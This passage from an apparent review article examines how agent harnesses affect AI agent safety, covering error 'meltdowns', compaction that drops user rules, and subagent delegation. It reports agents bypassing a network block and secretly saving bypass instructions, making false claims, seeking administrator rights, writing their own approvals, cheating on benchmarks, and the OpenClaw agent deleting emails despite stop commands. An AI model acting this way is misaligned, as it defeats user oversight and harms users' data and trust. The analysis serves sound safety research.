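The overall 64.9% therefore depends on the mix of errors the researchers chose. The definition of unsafe is also broad. An agent that gives the user a command for loosening a file's permissions can be rated medium severity, even if it changes nothing itself. A language model assigned the ratings, and in a sample, experts agreed with it on 96.5% of behaviors and 89.2% of severity levels.

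Four harnesses ran the same GPT-5 model, with 228 error runs each, and the agents misbehaved in quite different ways. Claw Code is a coding agent like Codex, while HAL Generalist Agent and Magentic-One are general-purpose agents. The table counts medium- and high-severity behaviors:

| Behavior | Claw Code | Codex | HAL | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing websites for the missing data | 0 | 22 | 94 | 60 |
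| Contacting third parties, or preparing to | 10 | 55 | 111 | 16 |
| False or unsupported claims | 5 | 94 | 8 | 3 |
| Weakening the security of a connection | 51 | 5 | 10 | 29 |
| Using or seeking administrator rights | 11 | 17 | 8 | 30 |

These large differences can't be due to the model, which was the same in every column. But the harnesses differ in their instructions, tools and loops, so the comparison doesn't show which feature was responsible. No harness was safest on every row. Codex agents made 94 of the 110 false claims, yet they disclosed 86% of their unsafe behavior, compared with about 55% for Claw Code and Magentic-One.

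In one run, a harness feature restarted an agent that had stopped. The researchers had asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, to analyze a data file at a web address that returned an error. The agent found that its network was blocking that site, so it stopped and saved a note about the block. The harness restarted it because the researchers had turned on a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches the user's goal.

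The agent then found a way around the block and saved working instructions for doing so in its long-term memory, where later sessions could find them. It went on searching for the file, which had never existed. In its final message, the agent said that it had bypassed the block but did not mention the saved instructions.

This run was part of a pilot with 40 runs in each mode. The agents showed 52 medium- or high-severity behaviors with the continuation mode, of which they carried out 35, and 39 without it, of which they carried out 26. The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is small. Opus 4.8 also often behaved unsafely without the continuation mode.

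Cutting runs short would prevent some of this behavior, but at a high price. Runs with meltdowns tended to be longer than other runs, so Jha and colleagues calculated what a limit on steps would have done:

| Step limit | Runs with meltdowns prevented | Successful error-free runs cut short |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.8% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 4.4% |

A step limit strict enough to prevent half of the meltdowns would also have interrupted more than a third of the successful runs. Typical limits of 20 to 50 steps would have prevented almost none of the meltdowns. A harness that stopped only at certain errors, such as a denied permission, would not interrupt error-free runs, but it would still end runs in which the agent could have completed the task by a safe route.

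### Whether these are harness failures at all

In every meltdown, the model chose the actions. The error messages were accurate, and the agent could have told the user that it couldn't open the file. The behavior appeared in every combination of model and harness, and the models came from four companies, which suggests a common cause in how companies train models. Jha and colleagues write that today's agents seem to be optimized to be helpful and complete tasks, with too little constraint on how they recover from errors.

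One run is hard to blame on the harness. A request for a data file failed, and the agent tried another address, which returned an ordinary search page with a success code. The agent's program printed the start of the page, which was plainly not data, but the agent analyzed the page as a table and reported its findings.

The harness can also reasonably be blamed. It provided an email tool and administrator rights for jobs as small as summarizing a file. When a tool failed, it gave the agent the raw error and called the model again, without any guidance on when to give up. This lack of guidance seems to be normal. Sethi and colleagues checked the standing instructions of nine agent frameworks, and none covered what the model should do when a tool fails. The differences between the four harnesses running GPT-5 show that the harness affects what the model does after an error. *Invariant-Aware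 Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* also found that the outcome depends far less on the model when the harness decides what to do with a failed result.

The replay and model-swap tests are less conclusive here than they were for the double refund. Changing the model never eliminated the meltdowns, so a strict reading of the model-swap test points to the harness. But the test can identify a model fault only if one of the replacement models behaves well, and perhaps none of those tested was careful enough.

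The replay test doesn't settle the question either. If the harness had stopped at the first denied permission, the agent could not have used administrator rights. But stopping there would be a new safeguard rather than a correction, unless the harness's documentation had promised that behavior.

Who is at fault therefore depends on what information the model had. When the harness reports a failed command as a success, as in the photo example, the harness is at fault, because the model's next step would have been correct if the report had been true. When the error message is accurate and the agent responds unsafely, the model and the harness usually share the fault, since either a more restrained model or a stricter harness could have prevented the harm. They also share it in the continuation case, but the harness is more at fault, because the model had stopped at the block and bypassed it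 only after the harness made the model continue.

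## Context management that deletes instructions

A harness can also change an agent's behavior by removing text from the context. For example, compaction can delete an instruction along with old tool results, and the agent then continues without that instruction.

### How compaction works

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied compaction in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. By default, it has three steps:

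1. After each model output, the harness compares the size of the context with a threshold. Most harnesses set this at about 90% to 95% of the maximum.
2. Once the context reaches the threshold, the harness asks a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarize the session. OpenCode's prompt asks for the work done so far, the current work, the files involved, the next steps and the reasons for technical decisions. It also asks for any user constraints "that should persist".
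3. The harness discards the history and starts a fresh context. This contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue.

The user's original request isn't in the new context, so its contents remain only if the summary repeats them. Some harnesses keep more than the summary. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, also keeps the most recent messages intact, according to its *Compaction* documentation.

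In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models summarize histories of about 100,000 tokens. The average summary length ranged from 350 to 860 tokens, depending on the model, prompt and type of session. Histories of 10,000 tokens produced summaries of 300 to 670 tokens. A much longer session therefore gets only a slightly longer summary, in which instructions must share the space with more material.

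### How a rule disappears

Suppose an employee at the shop asks an agent to go through an inbox of 460 emails and suggest which ones to delete. The employee adds, "Don't act until I tell you to."

| Stage | What the context contains | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The request and the rule | Lists the first 25 emails |
| After 300 emails | The request, the rule, 300 emails and the suggestions so far | Suggests 85 deletions and deletes nothing |
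| Compaction | All of this, plus a request for a summary | Writes the summary below |
| After compaction | The summary and a message from the employee, "Keep going" | Deletes ten newsletters |

The summary might look like this:

```
Goal: clean up the inbox by deleting newsletters, promotions and old notifications
Progress: 300 of 460 emails reviewed, 85 marked for deletion
Next step: continue with the remaining 160 emails
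```

The progress report is accurate, and the model can easily continue from it. But the rule is missing, and a request for suggestions has turned into a request for deletions. Nothing in the new context shows that the employee meant "keep suggesting".

Wang and colleagues ran this experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it an inbox of 460 emails and a delete tool that needed no approval. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

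Only 5 of 20 summaries kept the rule. The researchers continued the session from each summary five times, with slightly different versions of "keep going". The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 sessions with it (8%). These rates are rough because there were so few summaries.

### Deleted or overlooked

A model can also break a rule that is still in its context, and the user would see the same result. To check whether deletion caused the violations, an investigator can restore only the rule after compaction and sample the model's next action again. If the violations stop, the deletion caused them; otherwise, the model is overlooking or disregarding the rule.

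*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether an agent running GLM-5.1 would still follow a company rule after its context was summarized. When the summary left out the rule, the agent broke it in 60% of runs. When Chen restored the rule to the same summary, the rate fell to 0%. The rate was also 0% with the full history of 5,900 tokens, so the length of the session did not cause the violations.

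In the inbox experiment, losing the rule explains much but not all of the problem. When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it wrote its own approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The compaction summary may have contributed, because it could still describe the task as deleting emails.

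Overlooking is a bigger problem in longer contexts. Wang and colleagues gave three models a choice between an action that followed a rule and one that broke it, after histories of about 100,000 tokens. The table shows how often each model chose the action that followed the rule:

| Model | No rule | Rule in the full history | Rule given before compaction | Rule added after compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
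| gpt-oss-120b | 46% | 65% | 59% | 98% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45% | 46% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 38% | 39% | 46% | 99% |

Having the rule somewhere in the full history made almost no difference for Qwen and Gemma, which followed it more often after compaction than before. Turning compaction off would not have helped, but repeating the rule at the end of the context did. These are fairly small models, and stronger ones may be better at finding a rule in a long history.

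It is less clear whether to blame the harness or the model for a deleted rule, because a model writes the summary. Chen separated the two roles by having one model summarize and another act. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule, with 15 runs in each cell:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
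| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The choice of summarizer mattered more than the choice of agent. GLM looked safe when working from its own summaries but broke the rule in about half of the runs when working from DeepSeek's.

The harness and the model are both at fault by the replay and model-swap tests, since either a better summarizer or a harness that preserves the rule removes most of the violations. Chen's conclusion that the problem belongs to the harness and not the model is therefore too strong. The harness has more control over the problem, however, because its code selects the summarizer, sets the length limit and discards the original instruction.

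### How often it happens

Chen tested seven models on nine tasks. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by unrelated work and then a request that would break the rule. Chen's program checked the tool call directly, for example by looking at the recipient's address. The experiment had 1,323 runs, 189 for each of seven conditions.

No agent broke a rule that was still in the full context. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received it. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. Chen also sorted five models' runs by whether the summary kept the rule, including runs with text planted to get it removed. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't.

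Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write in English, but by only 6 points for rules against things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. A safety test that uses only obviously dangerous requests could therefore miss most of the problem.

The 30% figure comes from deliberately harsh compaction. When Chen lowered the limit on summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A harness that allows longer summaries should do better, at least after a single compaction. In a separate test, violations reached 78% after four rounds of compaction.

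Wang and colleagues measured whether the summary keeps rules. They inserted each of 15 rules into 50 long histories, which gave 750 test instances per condition, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the summary still contained the rule. They did this for chats, tool use and online research. On average, the summary kept only 17% of the rules.

The results behind this average varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the type of session. A rule's position also mattered. In tool-use sessions, gpt-oss-120b with one of the two prompts kept 36% of rules from the start of the history, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. This is a problem because people often state their rules at the start.

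The test is also somewhat artificial. The researchers made the chat and tool-use histories by joining separate conversations, so the inserted rule often had nothing to do with the surrounding work. But summaries also did poorly with 126 natural rules that people had written in software bug reports and feature requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of them.

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on long, realistic tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program by studying how the original behaves. The instructions contain three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write your own implementation. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

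Later summaries tend to contain fewer rules because the model writes them from earlier summaries, and nothing restores a rule that has already disappeared. But part of the increase may come from a change in the mix of models. The GPT models compacted more often than Claude Opus 4.6, so they probably account for more of the later summaries, and they also lost more rules per summary:

| Model | Average number of rules missing, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
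|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

All three models had the prompt that explicitly asks for constraints, so a request to keep them is clearly not enough.

Losses were smaller in real use. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 recorded sessions of people working with Claude Code. Users had given 269 constraints before a compaction, and 81% of them were still in the next summary. This is far above Wang and colleagues' 17%, probably because the constraints concerned the work at hand and the models were stronger. The summaries omitted only 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent could change.

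### Why benchmark scores barely change

A coding agent can recover most of what compaction removes. It can open its files to see which functions it has written and run the tests to see whether the program works. But it can't recover an instruction such as "don't use the internet" this way if the instruction appeared only in the conversation.

This probably explains why compaction had so little effect on some models' scores. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest, but its scores were similar. Claude Opus 4.6's scores also changed little. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent compaction on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, but not on ProgramBench.

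Rule-breaking can also go undetected because scores measure only the finished product. ProgramBench counts how many tests the rebuilt program passes. Unless someone separately checks for cheating, an agent that downloads the original source code could score higher than one that follows the rules.

In ProgramBench, agents that cheated started before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context, so the results don't show that losing the rules led to cheating. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating might instead cause the loss, because a model that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to repeat it in a summary. The evidence that lost rules lead to harmful actions comes from the experiments by Chen and by Wang and colleagues.

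### The OpenClaw email deletion

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent started deleting emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to." Yue wrote on X that the size of the inbox triggered compaction, and that the agent lost this instruction (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026).

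Yue had used the same workflow for weeks on a small test inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She called her confidence in it a "rookie mistake". A careful tester could still have missed this fault, because a small inbox may never fill the context and trigger compaction.

In Yue's screenshot, she asks the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it is doing, then tells it to stop three times by 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one labeled "Nuclear option". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and ended its processes.

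Accounts differ on how many emails she lost. Windows Central reports hundreds. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The "Nuclear option" command excluded recent emails and those on a list to keep, so "entire" is probably an exaggeration.

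Yue's explanation is plausible, and Wang and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in their experiment. The best evidence would be the text of the summary, which would show whether her instruction was still there. Yue also wondered whether she had missed an instruction to "be proactive" when she deleted all the ones she could find in the agent's files before the incident.

The failure to stop was a separate problem in the harness. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* explains that the code ends a run when the user sends one of a list of exact phrases. By default, any other message sent during a run goes to the model at its next step, and the model may not follow it. Version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list (OpenClaw, 2026). Yue had sent both, so the code probably treated them as ordinary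 messages. The phrase still has to be the whole message, so "Stop, those are my tax records" would go to the model.

### The Claude Code caching fault

A harness can also delete the model's own reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit and tool call. In its April 23, 2026 account, Anthropic blamed Claude Code's lower quality on three changes, one of which deleted this reasoning.

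After an hour without activity, the provider's cache no longer holds the session, and resuming it costs more. On March 26, Anthropic changed Claude Code to reduce this cost by removing old reasoning once, when the user resumed the idle session. Because of a bug, the harness kept removing it on every turn for the rest of the session and left only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model lost its reasoning for the current step too.

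Users noticed that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. The bug also kept caching from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. The company reported lower quality but no accident, and the bug didn't delete users' instructions.

This is more clearly a harness fault than a bad summary is, because ordinary code removed the text without using a model to select what to keep. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The change had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions.

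Losing old reasoning hurts some models more than others. When Salle and colleagues removed older reasoning before each compaction, GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6's didn't fall. Their method kept the reasoning from the last ten turns, so it was much milder than the Claude Code bug.

### Ways to keep a rule

Asking the summarizer to preserve rules helps, but when Wang and colleagues tried a prompt written for this purpose, it kept at most 38% of the rules in long chats. Users can make a rule more likely to survive by calling it important or repeating it, although the benefit of repetition levels off. Compacting earlier loses fewer rules each time because the history is shorter, but the harness then has to compact more often.

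A more reliable method is *pinning*, in which the harness stores the exact text of each rule separately from the summary and adds it to the context again after every compaction. This reduced violations to 0% for all seven models Chen tested. A pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, which is negligible in a context of 100,000. Pinning also didn't make agents too cautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full context.

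Agents can still break a pinned rule. When Chen added a fake operator message canceling the rule, agents broke the rule in 17% of runs. Labeling the pinned rule as impossible to override lowered the rate only to 10%.

The harness also has to identify which sentences are rules. Chen's method can't pin a rule that the user only implied, because it needs text to quote. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read every user message and add any lasting rules to a list. This kept 90% to 95% of the rules and took at most about 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens. It did worst on rules about what the agent may do, keeping 88% of them, and these are often the most important for safety.

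This small model might also have missed Yue's instruction. It is prompted to skip instructions that apply only to the current task, and "don't action until I tell you to" could easily look like one. The inbox experiment didn't test whether the model would catch it. The published procedure also describes how to add rules to the list but not how to remove them, so an instruction like Yue's could stay pinned after the user has given permission.

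Another option is to write rules in a file. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a guide by one of OpenClaw's maintainers, recommends this because OpenClaw's instruction files survive compaction, unlike instructions typed in the chat. A code change titled *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable* lets users choose which sections of a file the harness adds back after each compaction, and the default sections include one called "Red Lines".

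Files work well for permanent rules, and their main overhead is the tokens needed to reload them. But someone has to write the rule down first, which people are unlikely to do for an instruction about one inbox. Files also preserve bad instructions, such as any "be proactive" line that Yue had missed. After the incident, Yue's agent wrote that it had saved a rule requiring explicit approval before acting. That rule may survive compaction, but the model could still overlook it.

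It matters whether the harness reloads the file or leaves this to the model, because a model that has lost a rule has no particular reason to look for it. Salle and colleagues tested a version of OpenCode that saved the whole history to a file and told the model where to find it. The change didn't improve task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't report whether the change helped the models keep the rules.

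The strongest protection is a rule in code, such as a delete tool that does not run until the user has approved the list of emails. This works whatever the summary contains. The harness has to get the approval directly from the user, because one agent in the inbox experiment wrote its own approval. The rule takes time to program and interrupts the user, and a check on a separate delete tool would not have stopped Yue's agent, which was deleting emails with terminal commands.

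Code can enforce only rules that a program can check. A spending limit or a ban on outside email addresses is easy to check, but "keep the changes small" or "be tactful with angry customers" is not. The shop should therefore use code to require approval for deletions, and pin the rules that need judgment. It should also test the agent on an inbox large enough to trigger several compactions.

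## Delegation between agents

An agent can also lose an instruction by handing work to another agent. Suppose an employee tells the refund agent not to refund the kettle until the courier has replied. The agent then starts a subagent with the request "Work out the refund for complaint 812 and issue it". The subagent has the refund tool but not the employee's instruction, so it issues the refund without waiting for the courier's reply.

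A model usually requests a subagent and writes its task. The harness code controls which context and permissions the subagent gets, whether it may start further agents, what happens to its result, and when the whole task ends.

### Context and permissions

According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, an ordinary subagent starts without the parent agent's conversation and receives its own instructions, its tool definitions, the project's instruction file and the parent's request. The subagent therefore receives the employee's rule about the courier only if the parent repeats it in the request or somebody has written it in the project's file.

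The harness can instead create a *fork*, a subagent that starts with a copy of the parent's conversation. Recent versions of Claude Code let the model start forks without configuration. A user in the forum thread *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context* reports that newer Codex subagents also inherit the parent's history by default.

A fork would have kept the rule about the courier, but forks also copy the parent's mistakes. LangChain distinguishes workers, which continue the parent's work, from verifiers, which evaluate it independently. A subagent that checks whether the kettle is broken shouldn't start from a history in which another agent has already decided it is.

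Subagents usually inherit permissions too. In Claude Code, a subagent uses the main session's permission mode unless its definition sets another. However, Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that if the main session skips permission prompts, the harness ignores any stricter mode in a subagent's definition, and the subagent skips them too. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the Codex harness also reapplies the user's choices from the session to subagents, including the `--yolo` option that turns off approvals and the sandbox, even if the subagent's file sets different defaults.

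Approvals can also pass from a subagent to the main agent. When a background subagent in Claude Code asks for permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant covers the main agent too.

A restricted tool list is more dependable than a permission mode. If the shop gives its photo-checking subagent only a tool for reading files, the subagent can't call the refund tool in any mode. But if a Claude Code subagent's definition doesn't list its tools, the subagent inherits nearly all of its parent's. Shared logins are another weakness. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* states that subagents can always fall back on shared login profiles, and that OpenClaw doesn't yet support full isolation.

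A specification from Grida, a small software project, lets a subagent do only what both its parent's permissions and its own definition allow, so delegation can never add a permission. The drawback is that a coordinator must hold every permission its subagents need. For example, a shop can't let only its payments agent issue refunds if a coordinator starts that agent, because the coordinator would need the refund permission too.

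### How delegation multiplies

If every agent starts *b* others, there are *bᵈ* agents at depth *d*, and the total down to that depth, including the first agent, is (*b*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(*b* − 1).

| Depth | New agents, 3 each | Total so far | New agents, 5 each | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 13 | 25 | 31 |
| 3 | 27 | 40 | 125 | 156 |
| 4 | 81 | 121 | 625 | 781 |
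| 5 | 243 | 364 | 3,125 | 3,906 |

If each agent starts three subagents, the fifth level of subagents alone has 243 agents. Even with a cap of 20 steps per agent, all the agents together could make 7,280 model calls. If every subagent were a fork with a history of 50,000 tokens, their first calls alone would send about 18 million tokens, although caching would reduce the cost.

Harnesses differ a lot in how much delegation they allow by default:

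| Harness | Layers of subagents | Agents at one time |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1 | 6 open threads |
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 in the whole tree |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 active subagents per agent, plus a cap of 8 running at once |

The Claude Code figure of 20 comes from Kelly, who cites Anthropic's documentation in a blog post for the software vendor Waxell. Two copies of OpenClaw's documentation disagree about its cap of 8. One describes the cap as global, but the other applies it to each session that starts subagents, in which case it doesn't limit the whole tree.

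A cap on simultaneous agents also doesn't limit the total, because each agent that finishes makes room for another. One user in the Codex forum thread counted roughly 120 subagents in a single thread, although the default cap is six at a time. A depth limit doesn't limit the total either if one parent can keep starting subagents. As with the shop's reviewer loop, only a single limit on the whole task would be effective.

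OpenAI warns that a higher depth limit can turn broad instructions to delegate into repeated rounds of new agents. Anthropic had a similar problem without deep nesting. In a passage Willison quotes, the company reports that its early research agents started 50 subagents for simple queries and distracted one another with excessive updates. Anthropic relied mainly on better prompts to fix this, although a prompt is not an effective limit.

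*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) proposes a stricter design, in which the harness runs a fixed plan that agents can't expand recursively. This would suit the shop's refunds, which nearly always follow the same steps, better than it would suit open-ended research. Wei hasn't tested the design in experiments.

### Codex issue 13491

A bug report about Codex shows how copied context can lead to recursive delegation. Chen and colleagues describe what happened:

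1. A coordinating agent asked the harness to start a subagent with the setting `fork_context=true`.
2. The harness copied the coordinator's history into the subagent's context.
3. It added a handoff message telling the subagent to treat the next user message as its own task.
4. The subagent's model ignored this message, continued in the coordinator's role and tried to start subagents of its own.

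The model ignored a clear instruction, but the harness had made the instruction easy to miss. Most of the subagent's context came from an agent whose job was to delegate, and one message at the end contradicted it. In this account, only text distinguished the worker from the coordinator. The code had no rule that tied the right to start agents to a role stored outside the context. Such a rule could be very short:

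```
if caller.role == "worker":
    return "refused: do the assigned task yourself"
start_subagent(task, role = "worker")
```

Codex probably had some protection before the bug was reported. The code change *Add configurable agent spawn depth (#12251)* replaced a fixed depth limit with an adjustable one, and its lower number suggests that it predates the report. Chen and colleagues write both that the subagent "spawns" others and that it "attempts to", so it is unclear whether any further agents started.

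A depth limit counts layers and doesn't assign roles. It can stop the recursion, but a subagent that still acts as the coordinator may not do the work it was given. Other harnesses address different parts of the problem:

- Claude Code removes the tool for starting agents from ordinary subagents at the depth limit. A fork keeps the tool in its list but gets an error if it uses it.
- Qwen's design for forks searches the conversation for a tag that marks a fork, and rejects any attempt by a fork to create another. This check is in code but depends on the context, so it could fail if compaction removed the tag.
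- LangChain deletes the parent's final request to start a subagent from the copied history and adds a fixed message that explains the subagent's role. This makes the confusion less likely but doesn't prevent it.

The best protection would combine the code rule, which stops the recursion, with LangChain's cleaner history, which makes the subagent more likely to do its task. By the earlier tests, the model and the harness are probably both at fault, because the recursion would have been avoided if the model had followed the handoff message or if the harness had refused the request. However, nobody appears to have published either test for this case.

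### Who checks the result and ends the task

If a subagent assigned to check a photo writes "The kettle is cracked", a parent agent that receives only this final message can't determine whether the subagent opened the photo.

The Claude Code harness scans each subagent's report for text that imitates harness messages, and labels the report as coming from a subagent and carrying no user authority. A subagent therefore can't approve a refund by writing that the employee agreed. But the scan doesn't check whether the report is true. In *auto mode*, where a classifier rather than the user reviews many actions, the classifier also reviews the subagent's work before the parent agent receives the report.

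Long chains of delegation make errors harder to catch. In OpenClaw, each agent combines its own subagents' results and passes them up one level. A finding from depth five therefore goes through five other agents before it reaches the user. If each agent keeps the caveat "the photo is blurred" 90% of the time, the caveat reaches the user only 59% of the time.

The top-level agent normally declares the task finished. In OpenAI's multi-agent API, for instance, the root agent combines the subagents' responses and writes the final answer. The harness still has to determine whether the subagents have finished, and Codex waits for all requested results before it responds.

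Anthropic's kit normally starts subagents in the background, so the parent at first receives only a notice that the subagent has started. In one configuration, a nested subagent can outlast the agent that started it and then report to the main conversation, where the main agent may not know why anyone asked for the work. If a subagent runs out of steps, the kit now marks its output as partial, but versions before 2.1.246 did not.

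Confusion over who is still working can arise even with a single agent. In Codex issue 10828, the agent wrote that it was "continuing now" and would return results once it had finished, but the harness had already ended the turn, so no further work took place. A user proposed that Codex announce whenever a run stops unexpectedly, but a developer replied that there was little to do except train the model better. The proposal seems right, because the harness can detect whether a run is active and the model cannot do so reliably.

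Agents that check each other can also keep going indefinitely if their chat has no turn limit. Hou and colleagues confirmed 14 chats without one.

### HarnessAudit

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit, which audits whole trajectories, mainly to find failures between agents. They define a harness as a system (A, T, R, Π, Φ, Σ). A is the set of agents, T the tools and R the resources, such as customer records. The permission policy Π sets which agent may use which tools and resources. The information-flow policy Φ sets what agents may tell one another, and the protocol Σ covers delegation, confirmation and checking of results.

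The audit has three layers:

- *Boundary compliance* measures whether agents stay within the two policies.
- *Execution fidelity* measures whether they complete the task through valid steps.
- *System stability* measures how they respond to planted instructions, ambiguous requests and tool errors.

The benchmark has 210 tasks in eight domains, including finance, healthcare and online shopping. An average task involves 4.6 roles. In a refund task, for example, a coordinator might work with an identity checker and a payments specialist. The researchers tested ten configurations, each with one model in one harness. The table shows the main results, where higher is better and 1 is the maximum:

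| Harness | Model | Tools | Resources | Information | Completion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| OpenClaw | GLM 5V Turbo | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| OpenClaw | Kimi K2.6 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| OpenClaw | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
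| OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.23 |

The paper's text gives the best overall score as 0.32, but its table shows 0.41 for Gemini. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the highest task completion score but did much worse than Gemini on all three safety measures.

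The overall score multiplies safety by task performance:

score = boundary compliance × (0.7 × completion + 0.15 × valid actions + 0.15 × stability)

Boundary compliance is the average of the tool, resource and information scores. Each score starts at 1 and loses 0.30 for a serious violation and 0.15 for a minor one, with a minimum of 0.

Suppose the shop's agents complete a refund. One agent calls an unnecessary tool, so the tool score is 0.85. The coordinator twice opens payment records that only the specialist may open, so the resource score is 0.40. The coordinator also sends the customer's card details to the wrong agent, so the information score is 0.70. Boundary compliance is 0.65. If completion is 1, valid actions is 0.6 and stability is 0.4, the part in parentheses is 0.85 and the overall score is 0.65 × 0.85 = 0.55.

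Multiplication prevents a high completion score from hiding serious violations, but it also penalizes agents that fail safely. With the same scores for valid actions and stability, agents that broke no rules but completed nothing would get 0.15, while agents that completed the task with a boundary score of 0.2 would get 0.17.

### One agent compared with several

Liu and colleagues also compared single agents with teams:

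| Setting | Tools | Resources | Information shared | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.91 | 0.85 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Several agents | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

Agents in teams usually contacted a permitted recipient but often shared something they should have kept private. In an average task, more than half of the agents committed at least one violation.

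The drop in the tool and resource scores is weaker evidence that delegation is dangerous. The single-agent tasks had their own specifications, with one role that could use every tool the task required. In a team, the same tool call is a violation if the wrong agent makes it. The audit also counts each violation without adjusting for the number of actions, so a longer run loses more points even if its agents break rules at the same rate. The team's resource score of 0.63 is also far above the OpenClaw average of 0.35 in the main results, so the comparison apparently uses different runs or scoring from those results.

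### Whether the harness sets the upper limit

Liu and colleagues conclude that "harness design sets the upper bound of safe deployment". Only three of their comparisons clearly hold the model fixed. The last column below recalculates the change from the published averages, with equal weights for completion, valid actions and stability:

| Model | Score in OpenClaw | Score in its maker's harness | Change | Change with equal weights |
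|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.32 | 0.23 (Codex) | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.21 | 0.29 (Claude Code) | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.32 (Claude Code) | +0.10 | +0.09 |

These pairs are good evidence that the harness matters, but the choice of model seems to matter about as much. Overall scores within OpenClaw ranged from 0.21 to 0.41, and two models differed by 0.08 on average.

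The results don't establish an upper limit on the score models can reach in each harness. That would require running many models in each one and finding a score that none could exceed, but only two models ran in Claude Code and one in Codex. Gemini, which did best in OpenClaw, didn't run in the other two. Each task also ran only once per configuration, so the variation in scores between runs is unknown.

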